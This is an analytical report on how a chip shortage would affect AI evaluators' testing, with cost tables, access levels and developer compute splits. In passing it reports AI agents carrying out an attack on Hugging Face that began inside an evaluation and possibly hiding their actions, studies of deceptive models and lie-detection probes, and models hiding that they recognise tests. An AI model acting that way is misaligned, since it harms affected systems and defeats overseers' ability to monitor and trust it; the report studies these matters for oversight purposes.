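CAISI has been looking for outside suppliers to host and run open-weight models. Early in 2026 NIST asked companies whether they could do this for the centre, Hansen reported in the trade publication MeriTalk. NIST wanted them to set up new models and scale up quickly, run reliably and keep none of the data. It expected to award a contract by the financial year's third quarter, which ended in June.

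How well a hosting contract protected CAISI would depend on its terms. If the supplier had to keep a certain number of chips ready, the centre could keep working through a shortage. If CAISI simply paid for what it used, the supplier would be unable to provide the rapid scaling it had promised when many customers wanted to scale at once. NIST was also considering whether to reserve the contract for small businesses. A small cloud company would probably have fewer spare chips than Amazon or Microsoft, and less influence with its own suppliers.

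CAISI depends on voluntary agreements for access to closed models, and nobody in the federal government has to follow its advice. In a shortage, a company could legally offer it fewer tokens or a shorter test. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but according to Transformer, it has more influence within its own government. The developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and don't credit CAISI with finding any. Developers have more reason to keep supplying an evaluator whose work they find useful.

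CAISI's political position adds to its exposure. The White House removed a newly appointed director after four days in April, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a news aggregator's summary and so a weak source, reports that the centre still had no permanent head in November and that the head of its parent institute, NIST, was acting as director. If that is right, the person requesting chips for the centre would also be running the rest of NIST. However, closer ties to the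 White House could get the centre chips faster than any budget would.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department, possibly the Department of Energy, which has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. If the move gave CAISI access to the department's machines, it would have protection similar to UK AISI's. Transformer doesn't expect the move to happen soon.

### Academic groups

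Many academics had very little compute to lose even before 2026. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four AI chips at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Some groups will have bought more chips since the survey.

Four chips are too few for much of the work on large models. Four H100s can hold a model with at most 160 billion weights, and the model in the interpretability example needs ten H100s. Many university chips are older than the H100 and have less memory.

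The survey also suggests that a rise in cloud rents would not affect most academics, because they don't rent chips. They are more exposed to the price of new workstations and to queues for public machines.

Averages hide large differences between universities. Among 57 US computing departments, the best-funded tenth raised their research spending from at least $28.5 million to at least $45.5 million in one year, while spending near the bottom barely changed. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US computing research, made about a fifth fewer new grants in 2025. A few wealthy departments could probably afford enough computing power to continue evaluation work during a shortage that would stop it elsewhere.

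In the United States, the main public source of computing power is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives selected researchers time on existing supercomputers and AI systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the combined power of these machines equalled about 5,000 H100 chips. Researchers could use the machines for AI only part of the time, and NAIRR offered a total of about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours (a node is a server with several chips).

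One ageing supercomputer, Summit, accounted for 87.5% of the pilot's computing power, and its operators planned to retire it that October. The other machines together amounted to roughly 600 H100s. Other resources have joined since, so that figure is out of date. But the case shows that a public programme can lose most of its capacity at once, and during a supply shock it might be unable to order a replacement.

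Summit's rules also favoured large projects. They required applicants to show that their work would need at least 20% of the machine, which ruled out most evaluations. NSF's broader allocation programme, ACCESS, is more flexible, approving small requests quickly and putting large ones through competitive review. Even so, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of these national resources between 2014 and 2023, and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

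NAIRR supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years and is now becoming permanent. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre, which is still working out how the resource will run. The award that funds ACCESS ends in 2027. A shock in the next year would therefore hit US academics while they are between two systems, perhaps before anyone has written rules for a crisis.

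The British schemes have clearer terms. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the Gateway route, which is for newcomers and small projects, while AI Open Access is for larger projects.

| | Gateway | AI Open Access |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours per project | up to 10,000 | 50,000 to 1.4 million |
| Time to use them | 3 months | 6 or 12 months |
| Equivalent in chips running nonstop | fewer than 5 | about 6 to 320 |
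| Who reviews applications | UKRI and government staff | other applicants |
| Who or what gets preference | first-time users | six scientific priorities |

A Gateway award could run the interpretability group's ten chips for about six weeks. The largest Open Access award would cost $3.5 million to rent at $2.50 per chip-hour, far more than most academic grants would cover. But 34 awards of that size would use all of Isambard-AI's capacity for a year.

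Both routes are open to researchers in universities, companies and other organisations in the UK. The project leader's contract with their organisation must outlast the project, and an academic who leads an Open Access project must be a lecturer or the equivalent. The awards provide only computing time, so applicants must find the money for staff elsewhere.

Organisations outside academia also face limits on subsidy. In the Gateway scheme, compute can make up at most 70% of a small organisation's costs on a research project, and at most 45% if the project is closer to product development. A small auditor that gets 10,000 GPU-hours worth $25,000 for a research project must therefore spend about $10,700 of its own to stay within the 70% limit. If UKRI valued the hours at market rates and GPU rental prices doubled, the auditor would have to spend twice as much to accept the same award.

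Open Access's priorities are AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. AI safety is not among them, and reviewers score each project partly on how well it fits. An evaluation group could present its work as new algorithms or software, which the scheme accepts, but it would compete with projects that fit the priorities better, such as cancer research. Gateway suits evaluation groups better because its topics include algorithms that resist attacks and algorithms that can explain their decisions.

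Safety researchers do get time on these machines. Geodesic Research used Isambard-AI to train language models from scratch, work for which few outsiders could have afforded to rent the chips. The study tested how writing about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour, and found that stories of badly behaved AI made the models more deceptive, while stories of well-behaved AI made them less so.

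In a shock, the pause clause that protects UK AISI would put academics at risk. UKRI promises to give as much notice as it can and to help with rescheduling, but it doesn't promise compensation. Applications would also increase, and both schemes already choose some winners partly by lottery, so even a strong proposal might fail for lack of computing hours.

Public allocations are also too slow for urgent tests. A successful Gateway applicant waits about a month for access, which is fine for a long study of an open-weight model but too long for a group that has only three days to test an unreleased one.

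### Auditors

Private auditors such as METR and Apollo Research need tokens more than chips for most of their work, because the models they test usually run only on the developer's systems. They might pay for those tokens from grants or fees, or get free credits from the developer. A grant is normally a fixed sum, so it buys fewer tokens as prices rise. Credits can be safer, depending on how the developer counts them.

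OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. If the companies deducted credits at list price and tripled their prices, the lab would get a third as many tokens. If they had promised a fixed number of tokens, the price wouldn't matter. In both cases the companies would still need free chips to serve the lab, and under a tight daily cap the lab could use little of the £200 million.

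In July 2026, several testers told Axios that they were already getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. The shared, capped connections also kept them from running large evaluations in that time. Axios also found that compute was making it prohibitively expensive to build tests that could properly probe a model's hacking skills.

These accounts come from an unstated number of people, most of them anonymous, and they don't establish how common the problem is or that a lack of chips caused it. A developer might set a low cap for security reasons, or shorten a test because a competitor is about to release a model. Still, developers' computing power was growing quickly at the time. If they limited testers tightly then, they would probably be no more generous when growth stopped.

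Auditors are more exposed to this than UK AISI. They have no guaranteed time on a public supercomputer and no government backing when they ask for a higher cap. They can rent chips and test open-weight models, which would keep their staff busy and their methods current. But open-weight models are usually not the most capable, so this work would do little to close the measurement gap at the frontier.

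Some auditors want to test models earlier, which would change their exposure again. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with the wrong aims could cause harm during training or internal testing, well before release. The July attack on Hugging Face, which began inside an evaluation, supports his argument. But auditors testing during training would need chips at the same time as the training run. In a shortage, the developer would have to slow its most valuable project to free chips for the auditors.

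An auditor whose staff work inside the company might do better. With the employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, embedded evaluators could use internal systems without going through the shared connection. They would still need someone to approve a large run, and Microsoft's rationing of chips among its own teams shows that insiders can also face limits.

### Exposure by source and length of shock

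The ratings below are judgements based on the mechanisms described above, not measurements, and some could reasonably be a step higher or lower. They assume that deliveries stop almost completely. The sources are listed from most to least exposed in a shock lasting about a year.

In the first three months, evaluators that rent computing power by the hour are badly affected, while those that own machines are hardly affected. After several years, owners become more exposed because public machines wear out and their owners must compete for whatever chips factories can make. Developers would face the same problem, but they have far more chips and usually more money, so evaluators working on their premises might be better off than those with their own machines. The rating for work on a developer's premises is the least certain because it depends on decisions by a few companies, which could change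 from week to week.

| Source of compute | Evaluators that depend on it | Up to 3 months | About a year | Four years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented by the hour | Academics and auditors without their own machines | High | Very high | Very high |
| Tokens through a developer's interface | UK AISI, CAISI and auditors, for closed models | Moderate | High | High |
| Developer's premises | Embedded evaluators | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
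| Public machines without guaranteed access | Most academics, and auditors that win an allocation | Low | Moderate | High |
| Public machines with guaranteed access | UK AISI, for open-weight models and its own research | Very low | Low | High |

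## Whether computing power is what limits evaluators

A loss of computing power harms an evaluator's work only if computing power was limiting that work. An evaluator with three days to test a model may run out of time before it runs out of money for tokens. In that case, a higher token price would not affect its work until the price had risen a lot.

The limit that runs out first is called the binding constraint. If an evaluator tests through a developer's interface, the number of attempts it can complete is roughly

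$$N = \min\left(\frac{M}{c},\ \frac{R\,T}{k}\right)$$

where $M$ is its budget, $c$ the cost of one attempt, $R$ the developer's cap in tokens per day, $T$ the number of days and $k$ the tokens per attempt. Take the earlier example of a 250-million-token daily cap and a three-day window, with hacking attempts that use 50 million tokens and cost $10 each. Suppose that the evaluator has $1,500 to spend.

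| Change | Attempts the money covers | Attempts the cap and window allow | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 15 | 15 |
| Token price triples | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Token price rises twentyfold | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Developer halves the cap | 150 | 7 | 7 |
| Window grows to 20 days | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Window grows to 20 days and price triples | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The price has to rise more than tenfold before this evaluator completes fewer attempts. Halving the cap immediately lowers the chance of seeing a break-in that works one time in ten from 79% to 52%. With a 20-day window, money becomes the limit once the price has risen by half, and tripling the price cuts the testing in half. So compute might not limit evaluators today but could limit them once they have better access.

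### The case that other limits come first

Time is the easiest limit to document. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which applies to developers that sign it, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly run tests they already have and find the obvious problems. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software that lets a model act as an agent, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons.

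Testing windows didn't lengthen as chips became more plentiful. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that UK AISI had seven days to test Sonnet 4.5 before its launch in September 2025, eight days for Opus 4.5 in November and three working days for Opus 4.6 the following February. Three releases by one company are thin evidence, but they suggest that something other than chips, probably the release schedule, determines how long testing lasts.

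Evaluators also lack information. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds that a developer could share: what went into the training data, how the model will be deployed, what the company's own tests found, and which safeguards it uses. For example, an evaluator that sees a model fail a biology question may not know whether the model lacks the knowledge or the developer instructed it not to answer. A document from the developer might settle this, but repeating the question wouldn't.

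More computing power also doesn't give evaluators access to a model that isn't for sale. *Model access for third parties* (2026), a forum essay, reports that in late June the most powerful internal models were unavailable to the public at any price. It lists cost and rate limits as one of several barriers, along with the delay before release, refusals that don't apply to a company's own staff, and the lack of permission to fine-tune a model for a particular task.

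Brundage and colleagues show that little of a full audit depends on compute. They propose four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in what the auditor is allowed to see.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, and some documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more |
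| 3, high | Several years | All models' weights, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very uncertain, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor at the lowest level couldn't reach the next one by running more tests, because it would still need the company's permission to read release decisions and question staff. Even a very thorough test of a company's public model may miss the main danger if a riskier version is running inside the company. Brundage and colleagues do include compute among an auditor's needs, for running tests in parallel and repeating them. They also think spending on it might grow with the stakes and cancel out the savings from automation.

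Policy groups make similar complaints. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that Apollo Research, METR and CAISI lack the time and model access for rigorous testing. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reports on a meeting where about 40 experts discussed access for outsiders. It finds that access still has no shared definition, so an evaluator that gets too little has no agreed standard to appeal to.

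If these problems come from voluntary access, as Lawrence Chan told Axios, evaluators can't fix them one at a time. If an evaluator demanded a higher cap, a developer that disliked the evaluator's findings could shorten the window or invite someone else.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The outside inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of this argument because its terms are public. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general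 scope and terms of the work.

More compute wouldn't have removed the main restrictions. The investigators couldn't run the internal model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had never released. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and its own researchers couldn't use it either. The agreement also excluded three topics that METR had earlier proposed for such inquiries: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. An investigator would normally study the second topic by running the model in new situations.

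Better data greatly improved the findings. On the first visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much broader set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages, was usually the name of an agent that organised much of the work. They had thought it meant a stage in a project.

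But the inquiry also needed a lot of compute. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read them. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. That is as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit at the lowest level, and more than a fifth of the yearly compute budget in IFP's plan for a limited CAISI.

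OpenAI raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, reading all of them once would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. The investigators needed many such readings because they went back to the transcripts for each new question. METR calls the higher limits very helpful.

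So more compute wouldn't have let the investigators answer the excluded questions, but having much less would have weakened their answers to the seven they were allowed. The case also supports Chan's point about goodwill. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its staff worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

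### An experiment on trading one resource for another

More data or compute might make up for a developer's refusal to give evaluators deeper access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested this by simulating audits with different amounts of all three.

Their auditor is a probe, a small neural network trained to detect something about another model from its responses, such as whether it is lying. They varied how much of the model the probe had access to ($\ell$), how many queries it learned from ($n$) and how many adjustable weights it contained ($p$). They measured the best audit quality $P(\ell, n, p)$ for each combination. If two combinations give the same quality, an auditor can substitute one for the other. A better probe design might do more with the same resources, so the measured quality is a lower bound on what is achievable.

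| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe must find | The difference in a model's average predictions for two groups | Whether the developer reported the model's answer to a different input | Whether a reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models |
| Number of queries | From 4 to 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
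| Weights in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and probe size | Access | Access |

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average outputs for two groups. If a lending model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the gap is 0.15. More queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of deeper access makes sense because an auditor can see the model's outputs from outside.

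The manipulation task gave the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues imagined a developer that cheats by submitting the model's more convenient answer to a similar input. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A probe given only the model's final yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer (the stage of calculation just before the output) added 0.06. The first hidden layer, closest to the input, added another 0.05. More queries stopped helping after about 100, and a larger probe rarely helped.

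The lie-detection task used language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer honestly or to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table shows average AUROC scores. The 0.73 is calculated from the reported gain of about 0.17.

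| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers visible | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer visible | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Adding one hidden layer therefore helped slightly more than using thirty times as many transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Extra transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers with Mistral's model, but not, on average, with the other three.

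None of the three resources solved the problem of unfamiliar lies, where the auditor is limited by not knowing what to look for. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something. More training data often made the results on other kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to one kind of lie.

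### What the experiment says about a chip shortage

"Compute" in this study means the size of the probe, not GPU-hours. At its largest setting, the probe has 200,000 weights, which take up 400 kilobytes at two bytes each, so a laptop could run it. The model in the interpretability example takes up two million times as much space. Running the language models takes far more computing power than running the probe, but the study doesn't count it as compute. The finding that a bigger probe seldom helps therefore doesn't show that evaluators could lose their chips without harm.

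The number of queries is closer to what a shortage would reduce, since every query to a model uses somebody's chips. The lie-detection results suggest that deeper access to the model could protect an evaluator from such a reduction. Cutting the transcripts from 3,000 to 100 lowers the probe's score by 0.17 when it sees no hidden layers and by 0.06 when it sees one. However, these queries are short and need little compute, while a single hacking attempt can take 50 million tokens. The study illustrates a possible trade-off between access and the number of queries, but its results can't be used to predict the effect of a given rise in chip prices.

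Charnock and colleagues seem to disagree with Goyal and colleagues, writing that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, even with the full training data, an evaluator may be unable to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave) from outside the model. But they also say that deeper access can partly make up for a short period of access. If an evaluator can read the probability a model gives to each answer of a multiple-choice question, it may learn from one run what would otherwise take dozens.

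The two papers are compatible if computing power limits evaluators on some tests but not others. More queries can replace deeper access when a model's outputs contain the evidence, but no number of queries will help when they don't, as with the manipulated yes-or-no answers. Long agent tasks fall somewhere in between. The probability of the next word is weak evidence of whether a model will finish a 20-hour attack, so deeper access may save less compute on these tasks than on short questions.

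### Interpretability needs both weights and chips

Interpretability research needs both chips and access to a model's weights, and either is nearly useless without the other. A university group with a hundred spare H100s can't study the inside of an unreleased model if the developer doesn't share the weights. Even with the weights, a group with only four H100s couldn't load an 800-gigabyte model.

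Access, rather than computing power, is what limits outside evaluators of closed models. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access to a closed model. Brundage and colleagues place thorough interpretability work at their third level of assurance, which they thought might become feasible in early 2027 if investment began soon. Because this work hasn't started, a chip shortage can't disrupt it much, though it might delay the start.

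This limit matters because researchers can use interpretability to find things that other tests miss. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to discover it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team with only interface access failed. But they also cite a comparison in which probes that read a model's internals were only slightly better at detecting deception than methods that read its output. Apollo Research expects more capable models to get better at hiding that they have recognised a test, which would make their output less informative.

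The weights of open-weight models are free to download, so chips become the main limit on evaluators, who reach that limit sooner with larger models. The largest open-weight model in the lie-detection study has 72 billion weights, or 144 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it just fits on two H100s. An academic with four chips could repeat that part of the study during a shortage, but higher rents would make larger models even harder to afford.

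Some ways of giving evaluators access to closed models would use more chips. One is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where an evaluator can run tests without being able to copy the model and without the developer being able to watch. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried one on Nvidia H100s, though only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale. If chips were scarce, a developer might offer less of this access even if it didn't object to the tests.

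### Short windows make compute matter more

A short testing window increases the computing power an evaluator needs each day, though people who think access is the main limit often cite short windows as support. The earlier plan of 100 hacking attempts uses 250 million tokens a day over 20 days, but nearly 1.7 billion a day over three.

The time each attempt takes adds to the problem. Suppose one attempt takes 12 hours. An evaluator with three days can fit in six attempts one after another, so it must run 17 at once to complete a hundred. With 20 days, it would need to run only three at once. A shortage that slowed the developer's service at busy times would therefore disrupt a three-day test much more than a 20-day one.

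A longer testing window eases limits on daily capacity but does not reduce the total cost. The evaluator in the first table could do far more testing in 20 days than in three, so a tripled price reduced how much it could do in the longer window. If developers lengthened their windows to meet the EU Code, evaluators would worry less about caps and more about money.

The other objection is that a developer short of chips might ration evaluators' access. It might be slower to offer a special version of a model, such as one trained without refusals, because that version occupies chips even when nobody is using it. It would have little reason to withhold documents or interviews, which use no chips.

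Such a copy costs little, however. The model from the interpretability example fits on ten H100s. Reserving them around the clock for 20 business days, or four weeks, takes 6,720 GPU-hours, which cost $16,800 at $2.50 an hour. Even three times that price would be a minor expense for a frontier developer. A larger model would cost more, and heavy use would need more copies, but even the Hugging Face inquiry's $400,000 is small for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

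A developer could therefore protect its evaluators through almost any shortage, but the risk is that nobody will decide to do so. When every team's allocation shrinks, outside testers may lose theirs because they have no manager inside the company to argue for them. They also tend to need capacity just before a release, when the developer is preparing to serve the new model to customers. OpenAI's tenfold increase in the investigators' rate limit shows that a company can find capacity quickly, but it came after a public incident, when OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate.

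A chip shortage would also leave most of developers' other reasons for limiting access unchanged. The two main ones that Charnock and colleagues name are the risk of leaking trade secrets or security information and the staff time needed to supervise outsiders. A developer that refuses white-box access because it fears theft would refuse it whatever the price of chips.

### Which limit binds for which test

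The table gives a judgement for each kind of test as of late 2026. "Moderate loss" means something like the price of compute doubling or tripling while the developer keeps its caps and windows the same.

| Test | What binds first | Effect of a moderate loss of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Long agent tasks on an unreleased model | Days of access and the developer's cap | Small at first |
| Long agent tasks on a released model, by academics | Money for tokens | Immediate and large |
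| Fairness and other tests of average outputs | Number of queries, which are usually cheap | Small |
| Checking that a developer's reported answers are genuine | Access to the model's internals | None |
| Interpretability on a closed model | Access to weights or activations | None until developers grant access |
| Interpretability on a large open-weight model | Chips | Immediate and large |
| Removing safeguards from a closed model | Permission to fine-tune | Small |
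| Removing safeguards from a large open-weight model | Chips | Immediate and large |
| Investigating an incident | Records, agreed scope and access to the model involved | Slower and shallower reading of the records |
| Auditing a whole company | Documents, interviews and skilled staff | Hardly any |

Computing power already limits evaluations mainly for models that anyone can use or download, while access and time limit tests of unreleased frontier models. A moderate rise in computing prices would therefore hurt academics first and might have little effect on pre-release tests. If developers also lowered their caps on evaluators' use of the models, pre-release tests would suffer immediately.

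The limits shown in the table could change quickly. If Anthropic and OpenAI give embedded evaluators the access they have promised, computing power would replace permission as the limit on several tests. A chip supply shock would then disrupt evaluations more than it would now, although evaluators would probably still learn more than they can today.

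## Whether developers would slow enough for testing to catch up

A chip supply shock narrows the measurement gap only if it slows frontier developers more than it slows evaluators. During a shock, a developer keeps its existing chips but has to decide which teams will go without the extra chips they expected. That decision affects how soon stronger models arrive and how much testing the developer's own staff can do.

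### What a developer could cut

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that a developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, which makes models stronger, 5% for safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm, and 45% to serve customers. Company figures from Gan's paper and from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* show that real splits vary.

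| Developer and period | Split of compute spending |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About three-quarters on research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half on research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% on research and development, at most 38% on paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% on training, research and internal use, at most 27% on paying customers |

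These figures count dollars, not chips, and research and development includes some safety work.

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. In the filing, as Gan quotes it, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides how to split the pool, according to Tom's Hardware. In a shortage, it could move chips between uses without outsiders noticing. The pool isn't perfectly interchangeable, though. Anthropic also warns in the filing that it could end up with leased equipment that doesn't suit its needs.

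Gan infers that Anthropic values an extra unit of research compute above the revenue that unit would earn from customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use while customers wanted more compute than it could supply. Over the same period, it spent $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers and earned $16.3 billion, almost $7 for every dollar, which makes customers look like the last group a developer would want to cut. Gan's inference is plausible, although the $7 is an average and the next customer might bring in less.

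The blogger thezvi reads the filing the same way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In this reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. It won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford to turn customers away for some time. A developer in that position would probably ration customers' access before it cut capability research.

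But taking compute from customers would keep research on schedule only briefly. Suppose a developer planned to double its compute every six months while keeping research's share constant. Under Gan's split, giving research every chip that serves customers would raise its share from 50% to 95%, but research would still fall behind plan after five and a half months. Under Anthropic's 2026 split, it would fall behind after three months, because paying customers use a much smaller share of the compute.

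### Whether in-house testing would survive

Safety work uses little of the pool. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety between 13 and 20 July. If research takes about two-thirds of all compute, safety gets roughly 4% of the total, close to Gan's assumed 5%.

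The 6% figure is rough because it covers one week and, as Gan notes, relies on best-effort labels. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that when work served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which makes the estimate conservative. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also points out that some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

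News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni and Business Today describe it as safety's share of the compute used for research carried out by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute that went to research carried out by AI.

A developer would gain very little by cutting safety work. If it moved all of the 5% of compute that goes to safety in Gan's split to capability research, research compute would rise by a tenth and research would speed up by about 5% under the square-root rule described below. Some in-house testing also helps capability research directly. A developer learns from a hacking test both how dangerous a model is and whether the latest training run worked, so engineers would want the result even if nobody asked about safety.

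Some evidence suggests that developers accept delays for safety. Anthropic's IPO filing says the company has held back releases and restricted access to new models while its safety measures caught up. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* adds that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. thezvi thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. The filing isn't conclusive, because it was written for investors, and Anthropic made those decisions while its computing power was growing fast.

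Tests that a developer needs before it can release a model would probably continue. Exploratory work with no deadline, such as developing a new way to detect deception, seems much easier to postpone.

### How much research would slow

In Gan's model, research speeds up with more compute, but less than proportionally:

$$\text{pace of capability research} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

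Here $K$ is the developer's total compute, $x$ is the share that goes to capability research, and $F$ is how capable its best model is. The term $\phi(F)$ rises with $F$ because a stronger model speeds up research. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the pace grows with the square root of research compute, so halving that compute cuts the pace to 71%.

Gan applies the equation to a period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the top human experts. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, with compute doubling every six months. Gan chose that growth rate as an illustration, not an estimate, and calls it a fast case. Anthropic's spending on compute grew that quickly, quadrupling between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

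The paper assumes compute keeps growing and doesn't consider a supply shock, but the equation can describe one. If a developer's compute stayed flat from the first day, the same research would take nearly 32 months. A developer that halved the share of its compute used for research, while its total compute kept growing, would finish only about four months late. A long halt in deliveries would therefore slow research much more than a large voluntary cut.

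*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of such a cut, in which a developer reduces capability research from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. Under the square-root rule, research would slow to 55% of its earlier pace. If a developer's compute stayed flat and it kept the same split, it would fall to 55% of its planned pace after about ten months.

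Gan asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research delays better models but also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. If research has more than about 64% of the compute, the extra should come from research, and Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest that its research share may be above that threshold.

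In the model, safety spending also reduces risk more when it comes early. The model starts from a 75% chance of losing control of AI, a figure Gan takes from an example by AI Futures Project. Raising safety's share to about 15% throughout, by reducing customers' share, lowers the risk to 58%. Concentrating the effort at the start, with the same total reduction for customers, lowers it to 51%. These numbers follow from assumed risks and aren't forecasts, but starting early makes sense because what researchers learn at the start protects against every later danger.

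Gan's model also shows how a slowdown could do harm. A developer whose research slows spends longer at each level of capability, so an unsafe model stays in use longer and has more chances to cause damage. If nobody learns more about safety in the meantime, slower research raises the total risk. In the baseline, half of the safety learning comes from sources that need no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. If most learning needed chips that a shortage had made unavailable, the extra time would help much less.

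### Whether better methods could replace new chips

Developers can also improve models by finding better ways to train them on the chips they have. The strongest recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Globaia's summary, METR thinks Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

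METR's conclusion is uncertain, and outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations. The finding also has limited bearing on a supply shock. Faster growth in compute didn't cause the speed-up, but compute kept growing throughout, so nobody has seen how fast Anthropic would progress without new chips.

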